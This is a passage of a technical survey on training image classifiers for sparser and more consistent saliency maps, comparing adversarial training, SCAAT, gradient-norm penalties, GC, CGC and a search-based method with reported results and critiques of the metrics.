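Adversarial training also doesn't remove duplicate features. If two features are always equal, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ both lose $2\epsilon$ of margin, so adversarial training doesn't favour either, whereas the Gini penalty favours $2x_1$. Adversarial training favours sparsity because the attack is limited on each feature separately. If the limit were on the attack's Euclidean length instead, the attack would lower the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which is $1.41\epsilon$ for $x_1 + x_2$ and $2\epsilon$ for $2x_1$, so training would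 favour the model that uses both features.

Weak features can be useful together. Suppose 100 independent features each have $a_i = 0.05$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. With a weight of 1 on each, the margin averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so the model is almost never wrong. But an attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers every margin by 10, so adversarial training has to discard these features. The ordinary model's saliency map would correctly highlight all 100. Chalasani and colleagues connect their weak features to earlier work arguing that ordinary networks rely heavily on features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily flip. If that is right, some of the specks in an ordinary saliency map show information that the network uses.

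### Attacks compared with an L1 penalty on the weights

For a model with one layer, sparse weights directly give sparse integrated gradients. Chalasani and colleagues show that if $F(x) = A(w^\top x)$ for some smooth function $A$, then with baseline $u$

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(u)\big]\,\frac{(x_i - u_i)\,w_i}{w^\top(x-u)}$$

so a feature with zero weight always has a score of zero. They conjectured that adversarial training would also make the maps of deep networks sparser, with little loss of accuracy, and that it would do so better than an L1 penalty on the weights. They tested this with convolutional networks on three image datasets and with logistic regression on two tables of data, Mushroom and Spambase. The table gives the increase in the average Gini index of integrated gradients, and the accuracy lost, compared with ordinary training.

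| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On the two tabular datasets, the methods perform about equally, as the linear derivation suggests. On images, adversarial training gives much larger gains. Results for DeepSHAP, another attribution method, were similar on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Penalizing a deep network's weights makes attributions sparse only indirectly, whereas an attack acts directly on the input. The comparison covers only sparsity and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the sparser maps are more faithful.

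### From linear models to neural networks

Near a given input, a deep network is roughly linear, and the same calculation applies to its gradient. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, write the approximation as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \epsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|_1$$

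The second term is an L1 penalty on the input gradients of the loss. The approximation is good if the gradient changes slowly and the perturbation is short, but many tiny changes add up to a long perturbation. If each of $d$ pixel values can change by up to $\epsilon$, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is almost 400 times $\epsilon$ for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

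Lunk and colleagues went further with a theorem about the networks that training produces. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The objective is

$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f) \;+\; \lambda\,R(\theta)$$

$\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon$ is the average distance an attacker can move the output in the wrong direction, divided by $\epsilon$. $R$ is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is $|f(x) - y|$, the first two terms are exactly adversarial training. When the label is 0, the loss is $f(x)$, so the loss after the worst attack is $f(x)$ plus the largest increase the attacker can cause. For other losses, the objective is only closely related to adversarial training.

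The argument has four steps:

1. Let the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink at linked rates. For example, $n$ examples could go with $n$ hidden units and $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$.
2. Since $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ vanish, the average loss dominates. The networks approach a Bayes classifier, one that has the lowest possible expected loss.
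3. There may be many such classifiers. Among them, the two small terms decide which one training selects.
4. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon$ turns into the average L1 norm of the input gradient.

The solutions therefore have a subsequence that converges to an optimal classifier. Among optimal classifiers, it has the smallest sum of average gradient L1 norm and a multiple of complexity, where complexity is the lowest weight-decay penalty at which an infinitely wide network can represent the classifier.

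Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with points in a plane. Inside a central square, both labels are equally likely, so every decision boundary through the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary there, while adversarial training produced one that ran mostly parallel to the axes. Where a boundary is parallel to an axis, the gradient has only one nonzero component. With Euclidean attacks, the boundary was roughly diagonal, and the gradient used both features.

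In this theorem, sparsity decides only between equally good classifiers, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. This holds only as the amount of data grows to infinity and the size of the attacks shrinks to zero. The proof also requires weight decay to be about as strong as the adversarial term, and it doesn't cover deeper networks or the original form of adversarial training with the usual cross-entropy loss. Lunk and colleagues expect that some of these restrictions can be removed.

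A low average gradient norm doesn't guarantee an informative map either. Lunk and colleagues expect the selected classifier to have a gradient of zero at many data points and a sparse gradient near the decision boundary. Where the gradient is zero, the map is blank even though the prediction still depends on the input. This is saturation again, but here the training objective causes it.

### Does the explanation hold for larger networks?

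To test the theory outside its assumptions, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different attack sizes $\epsilon$, using five random seeds for each. They also examined ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Larger values of $\epsilon$ gave gradients with a lower L1 norm and more components below a fixed threshold. Even training with attacks small enough to leave accuracy about the same made the gradients noticeably sparser.

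Counting small components can be misleading, since shrinking the whole gradient increases the count. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity,

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

where $g$ is the gradient. Like the Gini index, it doesn't change when every component doubles. It is 0 when all components have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero, and it also rose with $\epsilon$. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 for ordinary training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 for adversarial training. The objective from the theorem gave 0.22.

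Their most useful experiment tested two other possible causes. Stronger weight decay hardly changed the Hoyer sparsity of a ResNet-18. Training against Euclidean attacks changed the network's robustness and the L1 norm of its gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly with larger attacks. Robustness in general is therefore not enough to make the maps sparse. This agrees with the linear example, where the spread-out model lost its advantage only under the per-feature limit.

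On ImageNet, most components of the resulting gradients were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero, so the gradients are not strictly sparse.

### Sparser maps, mixed results on stability and faithfulness

Bhusal and colleagues measured what else changes when the maps become sparser. On three datasets, they compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and a third with a smoothing block that they designed. For each dataset, they used 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives their results for input gradients. Higher is better in every row except output-side stability.

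| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
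| | ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised both sparsity and the ROAD score, which measures how much the prediction worsens when the top-scored pixels are removed. On Fashion-MNIST, sparsity rose even more but the ROAD score barely changed, so the maps became much sparser without becoming more faithful by this test. On ImageNette, accuracy fell by 25.5 percentage points and the gradient maps hardly became sparser. For integrated gradients, ROAD rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST.

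The loss of accuracy from adversarial training depends heavily on $\epsilon$. Bhusal and colleagues let the attack change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. Chalasani and colleagues used a limit of 1.0, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255, since on a scale of 0 to 1 it would let the attacker replace the whole image. With the larger limit, about 25 times the smaller one, the Gini index of integrated gradients rose by 0.10 instead of 0.08, and accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points instead of less than one. Weak attacks therefore seem to provide most of the gain in sparsity.

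Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output. For a map $\phi$ and logits $z$, the measure is

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\; c\big)}$$

where $x'$ is a slightly altered image with the same predicted class and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map can change a lot while the output hardly changes. Adversarial training raised it on all three datasets, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes at the expense of this kind of stability.

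Part of the increase may come from the formula. The numerator divides each change by the original score, so a pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 0.5 to 1.0. A sparse map has many scores near zero, where trivial changes count as large ones. Adversarial training also shrinks the denominator by making the logits less sensitive to small changes in the input. If the logits move half as much and the map changes as much as before, the measure doubles.

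Adversarial training improved stability by a different measure, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps of an image and a noisy copy of it. SSIM may have the opposite bias. Gong and colleagues tested a method that sets low scores to zero and found high SSIM between two networks' maps, even though the maps highlighted different regions. They attribute the high SSIM to the maps' sparsity.

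### Smoothing the feature maps

To recover output-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues inserted a smoothing block after the first block of the network:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$A$ is the feature map, the grid of numbers the layer computes for each channel. $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ blurs each channel with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, and the $1\times1$ convolution learns how to mix the blurred channels. The block then adds the result to the original feature map, so fine detail can still pass through. The block stays in place after training, so it also affects predictions.

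The block recovered about two thirds of the lost output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST and about four fifths on ImageNette. On CIFAR-10, it improved the measure only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary network. The type of filter also mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter gave the best result for input gradients, 10.01, but made integrated gradients less stable than they were under adversarial training without a filter.

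The largest gain in ROAD, from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, came with almost no change in sparsity. This gain is hard to interpret because Song and colleagues found that blurring a finished map usually improves its ROAD result. Smoother feature maps may produce smoother saliency maps, which would benefit from the same bias.

### What 65 people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three networks for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in random order and without knowing which network each map came from. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that they trusted the classification because of it.

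| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's and 15% the ordinary network's. Some described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharp but incomplete.

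Sufficiency here is the students' impression, whereas the sufficiency score for text measures a change in the model's output. The students saw only the image, the prediction and the map, so they couldn't check whether the network used the highlighted pixels, and their ratings measure plausibility. Maps from the adversarially trained networks got higher ratings for trust, although both networks make about twice as many errors as the ordinary one on these datasets. A map that increases trust in a less accurate network doesn't necessarily help its users.

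### SCAAT attacks only the low-scored pixels

Ordinary adversarial training penalizes strong features along with weak ones. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *SCAAT*, restrict the attack to pixels with low scores. The name stands for saliency constrained adaptive adversarial training, and the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X_i), y_i) + \lambda\, D\big(f_\theta(X_i + \delta_i^*),\, f_\theta(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

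$D$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The perturbation $\delta_i^*$ maximizes $D$ while changing only the fraction $q_i$ of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, each by at most $\epsilon$.

The method resembles saliency-guided training but replaces random masking with an attack, which prevents the effects of weak features from cancelling. In the earlier model with logit $2x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 0.2x_3$, masking the two weak features changed the logit by only 0.1 because their effects nearly cancelled. An attacker can lower $x_2$ and raise $x_3$, which lowers the logit by $(0.3 + 0.2)\epsilon$. Moving the weights to 0.25 and −0.25 no longer helps, since the change is still $0.5\epsilon$. The network can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the total absolute value of the weak weights, and the penalty doesn't apply to the strong weight of 2. The early rankings can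 still reinforce themselves, as in saliency-guided training.

Each image has its own $q_i$. After a warm-up period, the algorithm raises $q_i$ by a small step if the network still classifies the attacked image correctly, and lowers it otherwise. Images with a lot of background therefore tend to end up with a larger share of attacked pixels.

On ImageNet, SCAAT raised the Gini index of a ResNet-18's maps from 0.455 to 0.601, while accuracy fell from 68.7% to 68.3%. Training took 2.5 times as long. A version with a single attack step took 1.4 times as long and reached a Gini index of 0.578.

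To measure faithfulness, Xu and colleagues replaced 20% of each image with random pixels in 20 steps and averaged the drop in the prediction score. They did this once starting with the lowest-scored regions and once starting with the highest-scored. Their main measure is the second drop divided by the first, which should be large if the map is faithful. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 2.18 for ordinary training, 17.1 for saliency-guided training and 960 for SCAAT.

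These ratios look spectacular, but they hide what happened to the two drops. The paper reports the drop for low-scored regions, and multiplying it by the ratio gives the approximate drop for high-scored ones:

| Dataset | Regions replaced first | Ordinary | Saliency-guided | SCAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | lowest-scored | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| | highest-scored | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
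| PCAM | lowest-scored | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| | highest-scored | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | lowest-scored | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| | highest-scored | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and PCAM, a dataset of lymph-node tissue images, SCAAT made the network almost insensitive to the pixels that its saliency map scores lowest. This is an improvement in one sense, because a low score now reliably means that the network doesn't need the pixel, but it is also close to what the loss rewards. Replacing the high-scored regions had slightly less effect than before on PCAM and ImageNet, and much less on CIFAR-10, so an ordinary deletion test would probably have shown no improvement.

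### Choosing the penalty through the attack

Gong and colleagues generalize the link between attacks and gradients. Instead of a fixed limit, the attacker pays a cost $h(\delta)$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta \; \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - h(\delta)\Big]$$

With the linear approximation, the inner maximum becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + h^\star\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big), \qquad h^\star(g) = \max_\delta\,\big(g^\top\delta - h(\delta)\big)$$

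The penalty on the gradient is $h^\star$, the Fenchel conjugate of the cost function $h$, so one can get a particular penalty by choosing the $h$ that produces it. If $h$ is zero for changes up to $\epsilon$ per pixel and infinite for larger ones, the penalty is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ and the method is standard adversarial training. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change in each patch of pixels, the penalty is a group norm, which favours maps that highlight whole patches. If $h$ is zero for changes up to $\epsilon_1$ and then rises quadratically, the penalty is the elastic net, $\epsilon_1\|g\|_1 + \epsilon_2\|g\|_2^2$. Gong and colleagues also describe a version that uses human gaze maps, and so needs human annotations.

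If the approximation were exact, adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss would work equally well. Gong and colleagues tried this, but the maps remained unstructured, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimizing such a loss. Another possible reason is that the penalty constrains the network only at the training image, so the network can become flat there while staying steep nearby. Adversarial training also constrains it at the nearby images that the attack finds.

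They tested the methods on ImageNette with an EfficientNet. To measure faithfulness, they used DiffROAR, which removes the top-scored pixels from one copy of the dataset and the bottom-scored pixels from another, trains a new network on each, and compares their accuracies. A larger difference means that the map ranks useful pixels higher. These are some of the results:

| Penalty | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
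|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.465 | 1.81 | 89.0% |
| L1, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 0.567 | 2.95 | 90.5% |
| L1, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.620 | 2.12 | 84.1% |
| L1, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 0.655 | 1.97 | 78.9% |
| Group norm, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 0.501 | 2.57 | 86.8% |
| Group norm, $\epsilon = 1.00$ | 0.527 | 0.40 | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, $\epsilon_2 = 0.05$ | 0.574 | 3.24 | 87.7% |

Training against a weak L1 attack improved all three measures. Training against the two stronger attacks made the maps even sparser, but it lost most of the DiffROAR gain and gave accuracy about 5 and 10 points below that of ordinary training. So as the attack gets stronger, sparsity and this measure of faithfulness rise together only at first. The DiffROAR differences are only one or two percentage points, and the test, like ROAR, doesn't use the network that produced the maps.

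The elastic net also gave the most consistent maps when Gong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and on slightly different data. This fits the example of two features that always agree, where an L1 penalty leaves the choice between them to chance but a squared penalty favours using both.

Gong and colleagues also used artificial images where they knew which regions identified the class. With the elastic net, the share of these regions that the map highlighted rose from 44% to 66%, and the share of highlighted pixels that lay in them rose from 16% to 31%. Regions that only locate the object count as background in these figures. When the researchers scored those regions as a separate category, both shares fell, because the sparser maps left those regions out.

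The paper's claim that the method loses no fidelity is weaker than it sounds. Gong and colleagues compare each map with the plain gradient map of the same network, and their method uses the plain gradient map, so it can't lose any fidelity by that standard. Their label-randomization test is also less informative than usual. The adversarially trained network couldn't memorize the shuffled labels and gave the same prediction for every image, so its maps were zero everywhere. Zero maps are correct for a network that ignores its input, but they don't show whether the method can distinguish real learning from memorization.

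## Can a model be trained to keep its saliency maps consistent under augmentation?

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when it is flipped from left to right. Developers rely on this when they train image classifiers on augmentations, which are flipped, cropped or recoloured copies that keep the original label. Another family of annotation-free methods applies the same idea to the saliency map. If a network recognizes the dog by its head, it should do the same in the flipped copy, and the highlighted region should move with the head.

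### How far ordinary maps fall short

Let $A(x)$ be the saliency map of image $x$ for a particular class. For a geometric transformation $t$, such as a flip, crop or rotation, the map should satisfy

$$A(t(x)) = t(A(x))$$

This property is called equivariance. A colour change $h$ doesn't move anything, so the map should stay the same: $A(h(x)) = A(x)$. This is called invariance. For a crop, the comparison covers only the part of the image that remains.

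Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, measured how closely ordinary maps meet these conditions. They altered ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and computed the correlation between the map of each altered copy and the original map, which they moved in the same way if the alteration was geometric. They averaged the correlation over the range of alterations and divided it by the corresponding average for the predicted probability of the class. A score of 1 means that the map is as stable as the prediction, and a lower score means that it is less stable. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50:

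| Saliency method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Scaling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The last row is for one version of a method that distributes the output score backwards through the layers. For most methods, the maps were much less stable than the predictions, especially under geometric changes. Some of the instability of gradient maps probably comes from their specks, because the correlation compares maps pixel by pixel and gives a low score to two maps with the same general shape but different specks.

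A high consistency score isn't evidence of faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation was among the most stable methods but did poorly on a deletion test. Its map rotates with the input image because it partly reconstructs that image. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well on both the stability and deletion tests.

The newer benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports an even clearer case with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of a transformer's layers. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the method's maps are very stable but nearly flat. Stability also depends on the network. On the benchmark's measure of instability, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16.

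Training on augmented images with the correct labels doesn't seem to be enough to keep a model's saliency maps consistent under augmentation. Tětková and Hansen trained one ResNet-50 with a wide range of augmentations and another with only crops, flips and erased patches, and the stability of the two models' maps hardly differed.

### The basic loss and how to cheat it

The direct approach is to add a penalty for inconsistent maps to the training loss. Al-afandi, Magyar and Horváth (2022), in *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation*, used one of the simplest versions:

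$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \big\|A(x) - t^{-1}\big(A(t(x))\big)\big\|^2$$

The algorithm computes input gradients as saliency maps for the original and augmented images, reverses the augmentation on the second map, normalizes both maps and penalizes the squared difference between them. Al-afandi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with nine kinds of augmentation. The penalty raised accuracy in 13 of the 18 comparisons, usually by less than a percentage point. This suggests the penalty is a mild regularizer, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the maps are right.

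A network can make this loss zero without producing informative maps. Suppose a map has four columns with scores (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Flipping it gives the same scores. If the network produces this map for every image, its maps are perfectly consistent under flips but don't explain any particular prediction. A round blob in the centre is also consistent under rotations. It isn't consistent under crops, because it stays in the centre of the cropped image when it should move with the content. But a map with the same score everywhere is consistent under crops too.

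A consistent map can also highlight a specific region and still be wrong. In the 5-by-5 images of Ross and colleagues, the unfaithful map that highlights only the middle of the top row is perfectly consistent under horizontal flips.

### Attention consistency

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, applied a similar loss to coarser maps. Their networks assigned several labels to each image, such as "hat" and "jeans". For each label $j$, they computed a class activation map, the predecessor of Grad-CAM:

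$$M_j(m,n) = \sum_k W_{jk}\,F_k(m,n)$$

$F_k(m,n)$ is the value of channel $k$ of the last convolutional layer at position $(m,n)$, and $W_{jk}$ is the weight that connects this channel to the label. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the transformed map of the original image and the map of the transformed image.

In these networks, the average of $M_j$ over all positions equals the score for label $j$, apart from a constant. This makes it harder for the maps to vanish, but they can still be uniform. On a 7-by-7 grid, a label can get a score of 3 from a single cell with the value 147 or from 49 cells with the value 3, and the second map is consistent under any flip.

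On WIDER Attribute, a dataset of people labelled with 14 attributes, the loss reduced the measured inconsistency from 93.23 to 2.85 under flips and from 64.34 to 0.74 under scaling. Guo and colleagues didn't normalize the maps, so a network could also lower these numbers by shrinking the maps' values. That probably can't explain the whole change, since the values would have to become almost six times smaller to account for the result under flips. However, flatter maps would also reduce the inconsistency.

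Mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks images for each label, rose from 83.4% to 84.2% when Guo and colleagues used flip augmentation alone, and to 86.3% when they added the consistency loss. Requiring consistency in the network's internal features or final predictions raised it less, to 85.1% and 85.4% respectively. The loss therefore made the networks better classifiers, but Guo and colleagues judged the maps only by eye and ran no deletion or randomization test. In their example pictures, a network trained for consistency under flips still had inconsistent maps under scaling, and vice versa, which suggests that the training helps only with the transformation it uses.

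### GC adds distractor images

Another way to rule out a uniform map is to show the network something it should ignore. Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, place a training image in a random quadrant of a 2-by-2 grid and fill the other three quadrants with images from other classes. For a photograph of a keyboard, the "keyboard" map of the whole grid should match the map of the original photograph in one quadrant and be zero in the other three. The loss is

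$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big\|g_c - \tilde{g}_c\big\|_1$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $g_c$ is the Grad-CAM map of the grid and $\tilde{g}_c$ is the original map with zeros added for the other quadrants. Pillai and Pirsiavash normalize every map to sum to 1, so shrinking it doesn't help. The method, which they call GC, requires class labels for choosing the distractors but no information about where the objects are.

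The loss now penalises a map that is uniform over the whole grid, or one with a blob at the grid's centre. It still allows a map that is uniform within the keyboard's quadrant, as long as the map of the original photograph is uniform too. GC therefore teaches the network which image to use, but not necessarily which part of it.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of the map in the distractor quadrants fell from 21.5% to 7.4%, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4%. The share inside a human-drawn box around the object rose from 54.8% to 59.4%. The first measure is close to what the loss optimizes, and the second measures plausibility. Pillai and Pirsiavash report no deletion or insertion scores.

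They also checked whether the improvement extended to other saliency methods, using MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. With two other methods, the share in the distractor quadrants went from 74.89% to 74.90% and from 73.83% to 73.46%. This is only weak evidence of a failure to transfer, because even Grad-CAM improved only from 29.27% to 28.35% on that dataset.

### CGC compares each map with other images' maps

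The successor to GC, called CGC, borrows from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognize two versions of the same image among many others. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, require the map of an image to match the map of its own augmented copy better than the maps of other images. For image $i$ in a batch of $n$, the loss is

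$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(t_i(A(x_i)),\, A(t_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(t_i(A(x_i)),\, A(t_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $A$ is the Grad-CAM map for the network's top prediction, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which depends on the pattern of the scores and not their overall size. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Since the loss uses the network's own predictions, it also works on images without class labels.

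If every image has the same map, every similarity is 1 and the loss for a batch of $n$ images is $\log n$, or 3.47 for the batches of 32 that Pillai and colleagues used for evaluation. The loss is lowest, at about 1.65, when each image's map is identical to that of its augmented copy and doesn't overlap with any other. On the ImageNet validation images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a loss of 3.15 and the CGC network had a loss of 2.64, so the training moved the maps well away from the trivial solution but left them far from the ideal.

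The ideal itself is questionable. Many photographs have the main object in the middle, so faithful maps of two such photographs may be very similar. The loss then rewards making them different, even if this means highlighting less important parts of the objects.

CGC raised the share of the map inside the object's box from 54.8% to 71.8% and the insertion score from 0.486 to 0.522, but accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. Of these, only the insertion score measures faithfulness, and its improvement is modest. Pillai and colleagues assume that Grad-CAM is truthful and describe their goal as tuning a model to be explainable by a given method.

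### Replacing the gradient map with a search

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between two Grad-CAM maps doesn't show that the network used the same evidence in both images, because Grad-CAM's faithfulness is limited. Instead of Grad-CAM, its training method uses a search that hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

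They start from a network that already classifies well and train it as follows:

1. Divide the original image into 16 regions. Start with a black image and reveal the regions one at a time, always choosing the one that gives the best score.
2. Stop when the visible regions give the predicted class a probability of at least 0.7. The result is an ordered list, such as the dog's head and then its body.
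3. Discard the list if the network misclassified the original image, had low confidence or needed too large an area to reach 0.7. Such images contribute only to the classification loss.
4. Apply a transformation, such as a flip, to both the image and the list.
5. Train the network so that the same search on the transformed image would choose the corresponding regions in the same order.

The search is a method called LIMA, which some of the same researchers developed. With the weights used in the experiments, its score for a set of regions $S$ is

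$$\Psi(S) = p(S) + c(S) + \big(1 - p(X \setminus S)\big)$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability of the predicted class when only $S$ is visible, $c(S)$ measures the network's confidence, and $p(X \setminus S)$ is the probability of the predicted class when $S$ is hidden. A good set is therefore enough for the prediction and leaves little evidence elsewhere. The search is greedy, so it may miss a better combination that doesn't begin with the best single region.

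An optimizer can't differentiate through a sequence of choices, so Jiao and colleagues replace the comparison of sequences with two losses. The ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{r \in C_i} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |C_i|}$$

At step $i$, $r_i^*$ is the region that the transformed list requires, $C_i$ contains the other remaining regions, and $q_i(r)$ is the score after adding region $r$ to those already visible. Adding $r_i^*$ must give a higher score than adding any region in $C_i$, by a margin $\delta$.

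Suppose an image has four regions: head, body, grass and sky. The list from the original image is head, then body, and the margin is 0.1. In the flipped image, the head scores 1.1, the body 0.9, the grass 1.2 and the sky 0.6. The grass scores 0.1 more than the head, so with the margin it adds 0.2 to the numerator. At the second step, the head and body together score 1.9 and the alternatives score 1.6 and 1.5, so this step adds no penalty. With five comparisons in total, the ranking loss is $0.2/5 = 0.04$.

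The stopping loss requires the complete list to be enough for the prediction in the transformed image too:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.7 - p(S_k) + \delta\big)$$

where $S_k$ contains all the regions in the list. If the head and body of the flipped dog give a probability of 0.6, this loss is 0.2.

These losses prevent the uniform solution. If all regions scored equally, each comparison would still add a penalty of $\delta$, and a network that needed most of the image would fail the area requirement in step 3. The method also avoids the second derivatives that GC and CGC require. On one GPU, a pass through ImageNet took 5.4 hours with either this method or CGC, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training. This method used 38.9 GB of memory, while CGC used 64.2 GB. To reach this speed, Jiao and colleagues considered only four candidate regions at a time and applied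 the extra losses in one of every 20 training steps.

### What the search-based training improved

Jiao and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, using two sizes of vision transformer:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.4496 | 0.1363 |
| | GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.4269 | 0.1002 |
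| | CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.4095 | 0.3127 |
| | Search-based | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.6840 | 0.0515 |
| ViT-L | Baseline | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.4308 | 0.1396 |
| | GC | 89.78% | 0.15 | 0.3910 | 0.0855 |
| | CGC | 90.08% | 0.13 | 0.3858 | 0.1264 |
| | Search-based | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.5494 | 0.0214 |

The search-based method had the best stability, insertion and deletion scores on both ViT-B and ViT-L, and it reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Neither GC nor CGC improved stability, and both lowered the insertion score. GC improved the deletion score on both networks, while CGC made it much worse on ViT-B and slightly better on ViT-L.

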